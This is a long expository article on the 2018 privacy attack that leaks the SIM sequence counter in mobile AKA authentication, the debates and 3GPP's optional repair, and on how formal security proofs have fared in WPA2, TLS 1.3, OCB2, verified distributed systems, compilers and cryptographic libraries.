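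The equipment cost about 1,140 euros, not counting a laptop. Almost all of that was for a programmable radio, and the rest was for prepaid SIMs. The researchers attacked only their own test SIMs and phones. They ran the fake base station inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, because it is illegal to operate one in the open.

For the main demonstration, Borgaonkar and colleagues collected 1,025 challenges, sent 24 messages to the phone and received 12 resynchronisation replies. These were enough to work out the 10 lowest bits of the counter, and sometimes more. The talk in 2017 had already reported 10 bits. Collecting the challenges was the slow part, and would take about 17 minutes at one per second. Each additional bit roughly doubles the number of challenges needed, so learning all 48 bits this way is impractical, although they expected that a better-equipped attacker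 could get more than 10.

The researchers confirmed the flaw on SIMs from a few leading operators. Their claim that it affects every 3G and 4G device in the world is based on the standard, which all SIMs implement, rather than on a survey of SIMs. They could not test 5G because no 5G networks or phones were available yet.

Earlier research had put the range of a similar fake base station at 50 to 100 metres without an amplifier, so the attacker has to be fairly close. But the phone's owner is unlikely to notice the attack. AKA runs on the SIM and the phone's radio chip, which pass very little information to Android or iOS, so an app can't detect the attack either.

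### What an attacker learns

The counter's 10 lowest bits give the remainder when it is divided by 1,024. An attacker with two such readings can work out how far the counter rose between them, provided it rose by less than 1,024. The increase is a rough measure of how much the owner used the phone in that time. For example, if the first reading is 1,000 and the second is 15, the counter has passed a multiple of 1,024 and risen by 39.

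Earlier attacks with fake base stations revealed only what happened within range. The 2018 attack also reveals phone activity between two encounters, because the counter keeps rising wherever the phone is. Borgaonkar and colleagues give the example of a fake base station near an embassy. Its operator could learn whether officials use their work phones at home, whether one evening was unusually busy, or whether someone switched a phone off during a trip, which might mean they have another SIM. A shop could use the same method to estimate how much its customers use their phones between visits.

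The attack reveals how many times a phone authenticated over a period. This total does not separate calls from texts or show when they took place, and it includes some authentications that involve neither, since a phone may also authenticate when it attaches to a network. The attack does not reveal the content of calls or texts, whom the user contacted, or any secret key.

Activity monitoring also depends on how the operator generates sequence numbers. If they come from a clock, they don't show how many authentications have taken place, and the attack doesn't work. Borgaonkar and colleagues found no operator that used this method.

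The reused mask also lets an attacker recognise a phone without working out any digits of its counter. The attacker replays the same challenge twice and XORs the replies. If both came from the same SIM, the mask cancels and the result is usually a small number, because the counter has changed only in its lower digits. In the experiments, the result was never longer than 10 bits. If the replies came from two different SIMs, the masks differ and the result looks like a random 48-bit number. The test works even if two subscribers have the same counter value, because their keys differ.

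### A sceptical reassessment

In 2019, Haibat Khan and Keith Martin of Royal Holloway, University of London, argued in *On the Efficacy of New Privacy Attacks against 5G AKA* that Borgaonkar and colleagues had overstated the threat to 5G. In their view, activity monitoring is infeasible in 5G, and the method for recognising phones adds little to what was already possible. They based this on the standard and on earlier research, and did no experiments.

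An attacker can make a 4G phone reveal its permanent identity, but a 5G phone encrypts it. Borgaonkar and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker can request challenges with a single intercepted copy of the encrypted identity. Khan and Martin accept that 5G has no protection against reusing such a copy, but their main objection is that it is unclear how the attacker would know whose it is. In the most convincing scenario they could construct, the attacker follows the victim and watches the phone attach to the network while no other subscribers are nearby, and so already knows who and where the victim is.

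This is a strong argument against using the attack on large numbers of people, such as a shop's customers. It is weaker in the embassy case, where the attacker may have good reason to put effort into one person and wants to know what that person does elsewhere.

Khan and Martin also expected the attack to be slower in 5G, because a 5G home network waits for a response or a timeout before it issues another challenge, while a 3G or 4G home network can issue several at once. Another of their objections was that, in every generation, the home network's counter also advances when a challenge is lost because of bad weather or a network fault, so a rise in the counter gives only a rough idea of how much someone used the phone.

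Khan and Martin also disputed the claim by Borgaonkar and colleagues that the attack breaches privacy "more severely" than known location attacks. They consider a person's identity or location more sensitive than the number of calls that person makes, which seems right in most cases. They add that 3GPP would otherwise have listed activity among its privacy requirements, but this is less convincing because it assumes that the list was complete.

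The two groups also disagree about whether the flaw needs its own repair. An attacker can already recognise a particular phone with the older failure-message attack of 2012, which is simpler and gives a definite answer. Khan and Martin argue that any proper repair for that attack would also stop the new ones, whereas Borgaonkar and colleagues had claimed that the new attacks would still work.

The two groups are discussing different repairs. Borgaonkar and colleagues assume a repair that hides only the reason for the failure, so the phone still sends its masked counter. Khan and Martin mean the repair that Arapinis, Mancini and colleagues proposed in 2012, which encrypts the whole failure message, including the counter. Each group is right about the repair it considers. If 3GPP adopted the 2012 repair, it would not need another for the counter. Borgaonkar and colleagues say that one of the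 repairs they propose is similar to the 2012 one.

### A test on a virtual 5G network

Farah, Ahmed and Dreibholz were the first to try the attack in a standalone 5G network, which has its own 5G core instead of a 4G one. For *Experimental Analysis of Authentication-Based Privacy Leakage in 5G SA* (2026), they built the network entirely in software, using an open-source core that follows the 3GPP standard, simulated phones and a simulated base station. Their attacker could read, change, delay and repeat messages on the connection between the base station and the core.

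To test the attack, the researchers set the home network's counter to a known value, equivalent to 172 past authentications. With 257 challenges and nine replies from the phone, they recovered 8 bits, which gave exactly 172. Eight bits were enough for the whole number because it was below 256. On a SIM with a longer history, the same 8 bits would be only the lowest part of the number.

In another test, Farah and colleagues took two readings with three ordinary authentications in between. The counter rose by four because the first reading had caused an extra authentication. The error is small, but the simulation did not include bad weather or the other disturbances that Khan and Martin had in mind.

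An attempt at 11 bits did not work reliably. It required 2,049 challenges, and collecting them took so long that a timer in the simulated phone ran out and the phone started to register again. This is consistent with Khan and Martin's earlier prediction that collection would be slow in 5G. Farah and colleagues used the simulator's default timer settings, so the exact limit probably differs between networks.

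The attacker in this experiment had a stronger position than the attacker in 2018. Farah and colleagues call the position more accessible because it needs no radio equipment, but a real attacker would first have to break into an operator's connection to its base stations. They list this privileged position among the study's limitations. They also modified the simulated phone to skip a check that a real SIM would make on incoming challenges. They later found a way to avoid the modification, but the published results come from the modified phone.

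The experiment therefore confirms that resynchronisation in 5G leaks the counter, as Borgaonkar and colleagues predicted. It is much weaker evidence of how well the attack would work by radio against a commercial network. On Khan and Martin's main objection, Farah and colleagues showed that someone who has recorded a subscriber's encrypted identity can later check whether a phone belongs to that subscriber, much as Fouque, Onete and Richard described in 2016. But the attacker still has to find out whose identity it is.

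### How careful design led to the flaw

The flaw arose from a series of decisions that each made sense individually. USECA's *Intermediate report on UMTS security architecture* (1999) explains several of them. Siemens engineers wrote it for a research project while 3GPP was still working on AKA.

AKA's designers wanted to stay as close as possible to GSM, the 2G standard, so that operators could upgrade gradually. GSM authenticated subscribers with a challenge and a response, but did not let the phone authenticate the network. AKA kept this exchange and added a sequence number to the challenge, so that the phone could check that the challenge was genuine and new.

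A more obvious way for the phone to check a network is to send it a random number and see whether it can answer correctly, which would have made the shared counter unnecessary. But Borgaonkar and colleagues note that phones had limited computing power in 2000. This method would also have taken three messages instead of two, and the serving network would have had to contact the home network for every authentication. With a counter, the home network can prepare a batch of challenges in advance, and the serving network can use them one by one.

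The designers chose a shared secret key mainly because of cost. Public-key encryption would have required more capable SIMs and a system for managing the public keys. 5G introduced public keys, but only to protect the subscriber's identity, and authentication still uses the shared key.

The designers also worried about locking subscribers out. If a fault in the home network's database set its counter back, the SIM would reject every new challenge as old, and the subscriber might lose service for a long time. Resynchronisation prevents this, but it requires the SIM to send its counter over the air. To avoid lockouts, a serving network must also be able to ask a phone for its permanent identity, since it may no longer recognise temporary ones after a software crash.

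Challenges were easy to obtain because operators trusted each other. Under roaming agreements, a 3G or 4G home network answers requests from serving networks worldwide, and it has no simple way to tell whether the person behind a request is its subscriber.

Finally, the designers assumed that attackers would only listen. In March 2000, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published an edition of the 3G standard that already limited the mask to protection against passive attacks.

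That early edition did not yet contain the reusable mask. In March 2000 the SIM computed the mask from the authentication code in its own reply. This code covers the counter as well as the random number from the challenge. If the counter changed between two replays, the code changed, and so did the mask. In the toy example, the counter 0110 might have had the mask 1010 and the counter 0111 the mask 0011, so XORing the replies would not have removed the masking.

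In later editions, 3GPP made the mask depend only on K and the random number, which allowed the attack that the early formula would have prevented. Even with the early formula, a SIM whose counter had not changed would have answered a replay with the same message. 3GPP's *TR 33.846* (2021) nevertheless lists a mask based on the authentication code among the possible repairs.

### The proposed repairs and how far the proofs reach

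Borgaonkar and colleagues proposed three repairs, each of which changes how the SIM hides its counter during resynchronisation.

The simplest repair is to encrypt the counter instead of masking it with XOR, using a key derived from K and the random number in the challenge. Current SIMs and home networks can perform this kind of encryption, and Borgaonkar and colleagues believed that operators could introduce the repair through software changes in phones and home networks. However, the encryption adds no randomness of its own. If the SIM receives the same challenge twice and its counter has not changed, it sends the same encrypted value twice, and the attacker learns that the phone has not authenticated in between. The researchers considered an attack based on this impractical.

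Another option is to keep the XOR mask but have the SIM choose a fresh random number for it and send that number with the masked counter, so that the mask is different in every reply. The authentication code in the same message must still cover the random number from the network's challenge. Otherwise an attacker could replay one of the SIM's old replies and set the home network's counter back to an earlier value. Even then the code can repeat when the counter has not changed, so Borgaonkar and colleagues recommend computing it from both random numbers.

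The remaining repair encrypts the counter with the home network's public key, which 5G phones already use to protect the permanent identity. This repair and the one that uses the SIM's own random number need changes to SIMs and other hardware, so the researchers thought them better suited to new generations of networks than to existing ones. All three repairs can be adapted or combined so that failure messages no longer reveal why authentication failed, which would also stop the 2012 attack.

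Borgaonkar and colleagues did not want to rely on informal arguments for the repairs. They wrote that AKA is so large and complex that even a pen-and-paper proof would not give enough confidence. But their own automated proof, the Tamarin check already described, covers only one value, the XOR of a counter with its successor, over two sessions. The actual attack combines several such values from many more sessions, and the proof does not show that the counter as a whole stays secret. They called the proof a first step and left a more precise model to future work.

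Another gap is that neither this model nor the earlier one by Basin, Radomirović and colleagues includes the rule that lets a SIM accept recent, unused sequence numbers out of order. Khan and Martin, who found this gap, therefore call both analyses imprecise, but they did not show that including the rule would change any of the results.

The weakness in the simplest repair shows more clearly what the proof leaves out. An attacker who sees the same encrypted counter twice learns that the phone has been inactive, but does not learn the XOR of any counter with its successor. The repair therefore satisfies the property proved with Tamarin but still leaks some information about the phone's use. Borgaonkar and colleagues found that leak by hand.

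## How the mobile standards body responded and what remains in 5G

3GPP took up the attack in a wider review of 5G authentication. It opened the *Study on authentication enhancements in the 5G System (5GS)* on 20 December 2018, three weeks after Borgaonkar and colleagues submitted their paper, and put the resulting report, TR 33.846, under change control three years later. Such a report describes problems and compares repairs, but it is not binding. 3GPP can require operators and manufacturers to change something only through what it calls normative work, which means rewriting the requirements in a standard.

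The August 2021 draft of 3GPP's *Study on authentication enhancements in 5G System* lists five "key issues". Issue 4.1 is the leak of the SIM's counter during resynchronisation. The others are the failure-message attack of 2012, attacks that use encrypted identities, attempts to guess valid permanent identities, and a possible fraud involving out-of-date authentication results. By then 3GPP had decided against normative work on every issue except the counter leak.

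### No change for the linking attacks

In the failure-message attack, an attacker replays an old challenge and recognises the target's phone by the type of error it reports. In the draft, 3GPP described this as a breach of the user's untraceability and proposed a requirement that 5G "shall support mechanisms to mitigate the linkability attacks". The conclusion, 50 pages later, is one sentence saying, without a reason, that there will be no normative work. In the draft's table of the likelihood and severity of each attack, the assessment for this one is blank.

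The evaluations of the proposed repairs suggest some reasons. In 3GPP's cost comparison, all six repairs for this attack require changes to the serving network. An operator can replace its own SIMs and servers, but its subscribers also roam on other companies' networks, so these repairs need cooperation across the industry.

Some of the repairs also had flaws. In one, the phone encrypts its failure message with a key left over from its last successful authentication. A phone that has never authenticated has no such key and uses a string of zeros instead, which an attacker can also use. Another repair gives every answer the same format, whether authentication succeeded or failed, and fills the unused fields with random numbers. This hides the type of error, but 3GPP noted that it stops only one kind of linking attack.

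An attacker who replays an encrypted identity can tell from the messages that follow whether authentication succeeded, however well the phone hides its reply. An expensive repair to the failure messages would therefore have closed only one of several ways to trace a phone. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the failure messages unchanged, although 3GPP did not make it in the conclusion.

3GPP did give reasons for dismissing two of the other privacy problems, but they are less convincing. It rated the replay of encrypted identities as extremely unlikely, which fits Khan and Martin's point that an attacker rarely knows whose identity has been captured. It also argued that users face no threat because an encrypted identity doesn't reveal who they are, but elsewhere in the same draft it warned that a record of one phone's movements can compromise privacy even if its owner stays anonymous.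 It also described an attacker who already knows the permanent identity of a particular person, such as a head of government or a chief executive, and encrypts it to test whether that person is nearby.

In the guessing attack, the attacker encrypts made-up identities with the home network's public key and sees which ones the network accepts. 3GPP pointed out that this works only where the phone does the encryption, because a SIM that does the encryption does not reveal the public key. It added that knowing an identity is valid reveals nothing about the person who has it. That is true of the first step, but the draft describes another step, in which the attacker forwards the network's challenge to a phone and learns from the reply whether the guessed identity belongs to that phone.

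### Seven ways to protect the counter

Companies proposed seven repairs specifically for the counter. The table summarises 3GPP's comparison of what each would change and the main limit that 3GPP or the proposers identified.

| Repair | What has to change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the mask from the reply's authentication code as well as the challenge | SIM, home network | Amounts to introducing a new authentication algorithm |
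| Encrypt the counter with a symmetric cipher | SIM, home network | Major change to the existing algorithms |
| Encrypt the counter together with the permanent identity | SIM, serving network, home network | 5G only, and the SIM must do the encryption |
| Have the SIM remember rejected challenges and answer repeats with zeros | SIM, phone, home network | Protects only until the SIM's memory is full |
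| Send the counter at registration, masked with the SIM's own random number | SIM, phone, serving network, home network | Assessment unfinished |
| Generate sequence numbers from a clock | Nothing listed | SIMs already in use may need new settings |
| Mask the counter with the SIM's own random number, then encrypt it with the identity | SIM, home network, sometimes the phone | Depends on 5G's identity encryption |

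Nearly every option requires new or updated SIMs. Borgaonkar and colleagues had hoped that symmetric encryption, their simplest repair, would need only software changes in phones and home networks. But 3GPP judged that it would require changing the SIM and making a major change to both example algorithm sets that 3GPP publishes for operators.

Three of the repairs have the phone send its counter at the start of a run. If the counters don't match, the phone reports only the failure, and the home network uses the counter value it has already received. Koutsos had used a similar idea in AKA+. But phones usually identify themselves with a temporary identity rather than an encrypted one, and 3GPP had not settled whether encrypting the counter together with the identity would work in that case.

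Clock-based sequence numbers look like the easiest fix, since 3GPP's standard already allows them and operators that already use them don't need to change anything. Switching is harder for an operator that generates the numbers with a counter, because its SIMs limit how far a sequence number may jump, and those limits suit a counter. 3GPP warned that unsuitable settings would cause more resynchronisations and might leave a SIM and its home network unable to resynchronise.

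Another proposal, aimed mainly at the identity attacks, would have encrypted the counter with the SIM's long-term key K. Cryptographers had examined K only in the functions that AKA already uses, and 3GPP worried that a new use could interact with the old ones. It wrote that ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts, which designs and reviews AKA's functions, would first have to evaluate the risk.

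Computing the mask from the authentication code avoids most of these drawbacks. It requires changes only to the SIM and the home network, which the same operator controls, and it works in every generation from 3G on. Serving networks pass the message along as before.

### The disagreement in November 2021

3GPP's security group met online from 8 to 19 November 2021, and two companies proposed different conclusions on the counter.

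ZTE's *Conclusion on key issue #4.1* (2021) recommended no normative work for now. ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment, considered the severity "not high". It wanted a solution that removed the root cause and had little effect on existing networks, and evidently thought none of the seven qualified. Its revised text for the report was a single note that the attack does not work if sequence numbers come from a clock.

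In *Proposed conclusion for key issue #4.1* (2021), the American chip designer Qualcomm argued for the mask based on the authentication code, as an option for operators. Qualcomm did not think the attack was serious either, but wrote that "it is also not good that AKA has keystream re-use", meaning that the SIM uses the same mask more than once. It also thought the repair could add almost no cost. Operators will at some point move to algorithms with 256-bit keys, which requires new SIMs anyway, and they could introduce the new mask for each subscriber along with the new SIM.

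For the same meeting, Qualcomm and Thales' *Adding MACS as an input parameter to the calculation of AK* (2021) supplied the wording for the standard. The form for such requests has a field for the consequences if 3GPP does not approve the change. Qualcomm and Thales wrote there that the mask would still repeat, "which should be against security design properties". They based their case on a rule of good cryptographic design and mentioned no harm to subscribers in that field.

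ZTE and Qualcomm agreed that the leak exists and is not very serious, but they disagreed about whether a minor leak justifies a change. No formal analysis could have settled that. Tamarin can be used to establish whether an attacker obtains the XOR of two counter values, but not how bad it is for a stranger to learn that somebody's phone was busy on a particular weekend, or whether preventing this is worth the price of new SIMs. The models of AKA include neither that price, which operators would pay, nor the loss of privacy, which subscribers bear. Khan and Martin had disagreed with Borgaonkar and colleagues over much the same question in 2019, although both sides had the same theorems available.

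### What 3GPP adopted

3GPP chose the optional repair and in March 2022 added it as Annex J to TS 33.102, the 3G standard whose resynchronisation procedure 5G also uses (3GPP, 2022). The text is almost the same as the draft by Qualcomm and Thales. The annex is "informative", so it contains no requirements, and it introduces the new mask with "If this is a concern to an operator". The main part of the standard still describes the old mask.

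With the new mask, the SIM first computes the authentication code for its reply from K, the challenge and its counter. It then computes

mask = f(K, RAND, authentication code)

and sends the masked counter together with the code. The home network seems to face a circular problem, because it needs the counter to check the code and the code to unmask the counter. But the code travels unmasked, so the home network can read it, compute the mask, recover the counter and only then check that the code is right. As in the early edition of the standard from March 2000, the mask now changes whenever the counter does.

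Two different counters could still produce the same code by chance. Qualcomm estimated that a SIM would have to answer the same challenge about 2³² (four billion) times before this became a concern.

Annex J specifies the new function's inputs and outputs but not how to compute it, so an operator that wanted the repair still needed an algorithm. Three years later, 3GPP's *Specification of an example algorithm for f5** function for MILENAGE and TUAK* (2025) provided one for each of the two existing example sets, MILENAGE and Tuak. A newer set with 256-bit keys, MILENAGE-256, already includes an equivalent function. ETSI (2026) has since published the same specification under its own number, and the repair is still an "optional security enhancement".

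Much of the security analysis in 3GPP's specification concerns the risk of the new function interacting with the old ones. MILENAGE uses the same cipher and key for all its functions. If the new function gave the cipher the same input as an old one, both would get the same output, and a value meant to be secret might match one sent unencrypted.

3GPP proves that, with the same key and challenge, the new function never gives the cipher the same input as any of the other functions. The new function fills the cipher's 128-bit input by writing the 64-bit authentication code twice and flipping the first two bits. With a code of only four bits, 1011, the doubled value 1011 1011 becomes 0111 1011. The flip makes the two halves differ, while the function that computes authentication codes uses a value with two identical halves at this point, so the two values can never be equal. For the remaining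 functions, the proof uses the number of 1s in each input. If that number is even for the new function, it is odd for the others, and vice versa.

This short proof settles a precise question, but 3GPP relied on judgement for the broader question of whether the new mask hides the counter well enough. It considered the construction sound because it resembles known methods of protecting other ciphers against repeated random numbers. It also acknowledged a remaining leak. If a phone has not authenticated between two replays, its counter is the same, so its reply is identical and the attacker can recognise it. The simplest repair that Borgaonkar and colleagues proposed has the same weakness. 3GPP saw no way to remove the leak without substantial changes to AKA, and called the new function "a good compromise".

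### What an attacker can still do

The new mask prevents an attacker from estimating how much somebody uses a phone. It gives much less protection against tracing, even though 3GPP describes it as a response to a "subscriber traceability issue". In the specification's account of the attack, the attacker recognises the phone by the type of error before looking at the masked counter, and the new mask does not change this step.

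The error messages have not changed either. School of Specs' *24.501v20.0.0*, a copy of a recent version of the standard for signalling between 5G phones and networks, still lists "MAC failure" with its own cause number. Khan and Martin had argued that properly repairing the failure messages would make a separate repair for the counter unnecessary. 3GPP instead offered a repair for the counter.

Basin and co-authors wrote in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025 that the reported flaws had been fixed except for one privacy flaw, which is hard to remove because AKA's design relies on counters. This fits Koutsos's 2018 conjecture that full unlinkability cannot be achieved under AKA's constraints.

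Encrypting the permanent identity remains the largest privacy improvement in 5G, but companies disagree about how much inconvenience it justifies. At a meeting in November 2024, 3GPP (2024) discussed what a phone should do when this encryption fails. China Mobile wanted to keep the connection even if there were security issues. Vivo, a phone maker, thought users rather than operators should make this decision about their own privacy. The GSMA considered the case rare and was inclined to follow the operators if they preferred not to take the risk.

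Whether the counter still leaks depends on the subscriber's operator and SIM. An operator that uses a counter has to add the new function to its home network and issue SIMs that support it, and a subscriber with an older SIM gets no benefit until it is replaced or updated. The standards don't require operators to do any of this. When Farah, Ahmed and Dreibholz built a virtual 5G network from an open-source core that follows the 3GPP standard, the counter still leaked. They published that result in 2026, nine years after the mobile industry first heard about the flaw and four years after 3GPP described a fix.

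## How proofs have fared in other security-critical systems

The proofs about AKA held, and the 2018 attack used something the models had left out. We can't tell from one protocol how common that is, or whether guarantees more often fail in some other way. Researchers have studied several other systems with proofs and found where the defects were, and in some cases counted them.

### WPA2 and TLS 1.3

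The case most like AKA is WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks adopted in the 2000s. A device joins the network through a four-message handshake, in which it and the access point agree on a fresh session key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake authenticates both sides and keeps the key secret. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key-reinstallation attack, which lets an attacker within radio range decrypt some of a device's traffic.

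When the device receives the third message, it installs the session key, which means it starts encrypting with the key and sets a packet counter to its starting value. It computes each packet's mask from the key and the counter, so it must never use the same counter value twice with the same key. Because radio messages can get lost, the access point repeats the third message if it receives no answer. Many devices reacted to the repeat by installing the same key again and resetting the counter. An attacker could cause this by holding back the device's answer, and so obtain two packets encrypted with the same mask, which is the same mistake as in AKA's resynchronisation messages.

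"A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS" (2005) proved that the handshake used in WPA2, a Wi-Fi security protocol, keeps the session key secret. In 2017, the KRACK attack showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which resets the counters used in encryption and can expose traffic. The theorem remained true, because the attacker never learns the key. The proof modelled how the two sides agree on a key, but not when the device starts to use it, so the model could not represent a key being installed twice.

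The first repairs did not cover everything either. Vanhoef and Piessens reported in *Release the Kraken* (2018) that an attacker could still make devices reinstall the group key, which protects broadcast traffic, by combining messages from two parts of the standard. Some devices also accepted replayed handshake messages or reused their random numbers. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that prevention was harder than they had expected and that a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard would help. Other researchers later built one for WPA2, relaxing the usual assumption of perfect cryptography so that the model's attacker can exploit a repeated counter value. Their analysis finds the key-reinstallation attacks when the countermeasures are left out, and they proved that the keys stay secret when certain countermeasures are included. So the tools could handle this kind of flaw once somebody knew to model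 it, as with the check for AKA's counter.

Researchers analysed TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures most web traffic, before the standard was final. The standard went through 28 drafts. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) recounts that one team modelled draft 18 in ProVerif and used CryptoVerif to produce the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for it. Another team checked the handshake of draft 21 with Tamarin and found a behaviour that weakened authentication in some implementations. The paper says this second analysis strongly influenced the final draft.

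TLS 1.3 is good evidence that formal analysis can improve a protocol while its designers are still free to change it. 3GPP had less freedom with AKA's counter, which 5G inherited from 3G. TLS 1.3 is weaker evidence about how many attacks remain, because each team proved particular properties of a particular draft. The researchers who verified an implementation of TLS 1.2 in 2013 acknowledged that ruling out timing attacks would take different tools.

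### OCB2 and its faulty proof

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the recipient detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway proposed it in 2004 with a proof of security, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. According to the proof, if the underlying cipher is sound, an attacker has almost no chance of breaking OCB2 until the user has processed around 2⁶⁴ blocks with one key. A known attack at that limit would need about 300 exabytes of data.

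Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker needs only one encrypted message, one decryption request and a few XOR operations to produce a forgery that the recipient always accepts. The attack works whichever cipher OCB2 uses. With slightly more requests, the attacker can forge any message and decrypt other people's messages. The researchers confirmed this by attacking the reference implementation.

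The error concerns a building block that works in two modes. Both combine the message block M with a secret mask Δ and encrypt the result with the cipher E, but only one of them adds the mask again afterwards:

mode 1: E(M XOR Δ)

mode 2: E(M XOR Δ) XOR Δ

If OCB2 runs both modes on the same input, the XOR of the two outputs is the mask Δ, which is then no longer secret. Rogaway knew this and in 2004 stated a rule against using the building block that way. The proof assumed that OCB2 follows the rule. It usually does, but an attacker can make the recipient break it while decrypting the last block of a forged message.

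Cryptographers had studied OCB2 for 15 years without noticing the flaw. Two other researchers had published a further security argument for it, which the attack also contradicts. Inoue and colleagues found that one extra XOR per message repairs the scheme and makes a proof possible, although the repaired version is incompatible with the old one. They found no such problem in the closely related OCB1 or OCB3. The ISO working group advised people to stop using OCB2.

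The failure of OCB2's proof resembles that of the proof for PRIV-AKA, the AKA variant that Koutsos showed was not unlinkable as claimed. Both proofs were written for people to read, not for software to check, and both missed a case that arises only when an attacker sends something unexpected. A proof checker would have required proof that OCB2 obeys the rule at every step, which nobody could have supplied.

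### Bugs at the edge of verified code

Machine-checked proofs about software should avoid that kind of error. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the errors that remain in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and should give consistent answers even when servers crash or messages get lost.

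The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and the specifications, checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others, and running the servers while a test program duplicated packets, reordered them and interrupted disk writes.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the operating system or network | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
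| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true |
| Verified protocol code | 0 | |

The shim layers and other interface parts came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of what the proofs rely on. Most of the bugs there came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that could lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with older data. One Verdi crash even occurred in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function used too much memory when a server had fallen far behind, and the proof did not model memory use.

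The build tool's bug shows that a sound checker is not enough if another program can misreport its result. The tool read the first line of the checker's output, found no errors listed, and stopped before the line reporting the crash. It would have passed a program that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues found no serious bug in any verifier's reasoning component.

Fonseca and colleagues also disagreed with IronFleet's developers about whether one of the two specification bugs was a bug. IronFleet's code ensured that the server carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of consistency did not include the property, and they added a comment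 to the source code to say so.

More than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, while a sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs among 555. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users and features. Among the verified systems, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs.

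The researchers think this is because a proof works as a second copy of the programmer's intentions. A mistake in verified code goes unnoticed only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake, whereas a mistake in unverified code can go unnoticed on its own. This suggests testing the unverified parts hardest, and the researchers' tests for those parts alone detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

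### Compilers and the seL4 kernel

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, allow the cleanest comparison because researchers can run the same tests on verified and ordinary ones. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the outputs. If one output gave a different answer from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

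Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC and LLVM, which were tested most, accounted for 79 and 202 of the bugs.

One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program should. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's front end, the part that reads C, which the proof did not yet cover. In one, a comparison that should have given 1 gave 0. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on the number in a certain instruction. CompCert therefore generated instructions with numbers that were too large, and the next tool in the chain rejected them.

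Yang and colleagues then tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors, including in its middle part, which rearranges programs to make them faster. They had found 49 bugs in the corresponding part of GCC and 75 in LLVM's. The tests covered only programs that Csmith could generate, which did not include floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory. Even so, the proof probably deserves much of the credit for the result.

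The same pattern held in 2022, when *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* reviewed the bugs found in CompCert up to then. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last step, which expands and prints the processor instructions. A comment under Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify* mentions that Csmith also made the compiler stop with internal errors. Such a failure is a nuisance but doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when CompCert produces code.

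Engineers can use such findings to decide what to prove next. After the reports by Yang and colleagues, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end rules behind the bugs. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), Berard and Kreckel describe a more recent example from the nuclear company Framatome, which uses CompCert to compile software that shuts down reactors in an emergency. Framatome avoids every CompCert extension that lacks a proof. Its programs copy a lot of data, and unverified code in CompCert's last step turned each copy into instructions. Berard and Kreckel moved this job to an earlier step with a proof to make the programs faster, and the change also made the unverified part of CompCert smaller.

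In addition to using CompCert, Framatome checks the C code that a generator produces from its engineers' diagrams. A separate program, which shares no source code with the generator, checks that every block and connection in the diagram appears in the C code and that the blocks run in a permissible order. The two programs could still contain the same mistake, but this is less likely than if one team had reused the other's code.

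Yang and colleagues point out that a faulty compiler can also undermine proofs about other software, such as seL4. This is an operating system kernel, the central program that controls what all other programs can do, and its developers proved that its C code meets a specification. According to their published list of assumptions, the hardware, the kernel's assembly code and the code that starts the machine must work as described, and devices that can write directly to memory must be switched off or trustworthy. The correctness proof does not cover leaks through timing. The list used to include the compiler, but the developers removed it for some processors by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

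An operator reading this list can see that a dishonest network card is a danger. The 5G draft had no such list.

### Verified cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic libraries encrypt and sign data in browsers, phones and messaging apps. They suit formal verification because a mathematical standard defines what each function should compute. HACL*, one of the best-known verified libraries, has been in use since 2017, including in Firefox and Linux. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan, who has worked closely on HACL*, counts two errors in its specifications over nine years. Bugs were more common in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the 135,000 generated lines.

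Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also maintains libcrux, a newer Rust library that became the subject of a dispute in 2026. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, reported 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. According to his *Verification Theatre* (2026), nine of them were in unverified code. One made messages fail to decrypt in Signal's new post-quantum protocol. Another let a message counter overflow and start again from zero, so the library encrypted different messages with the same key and counter value.

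The other four were in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan had written on 12 February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code so far. Symbolic Software replied with three examples in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". All three concern ML-KEM, a key-agreement standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

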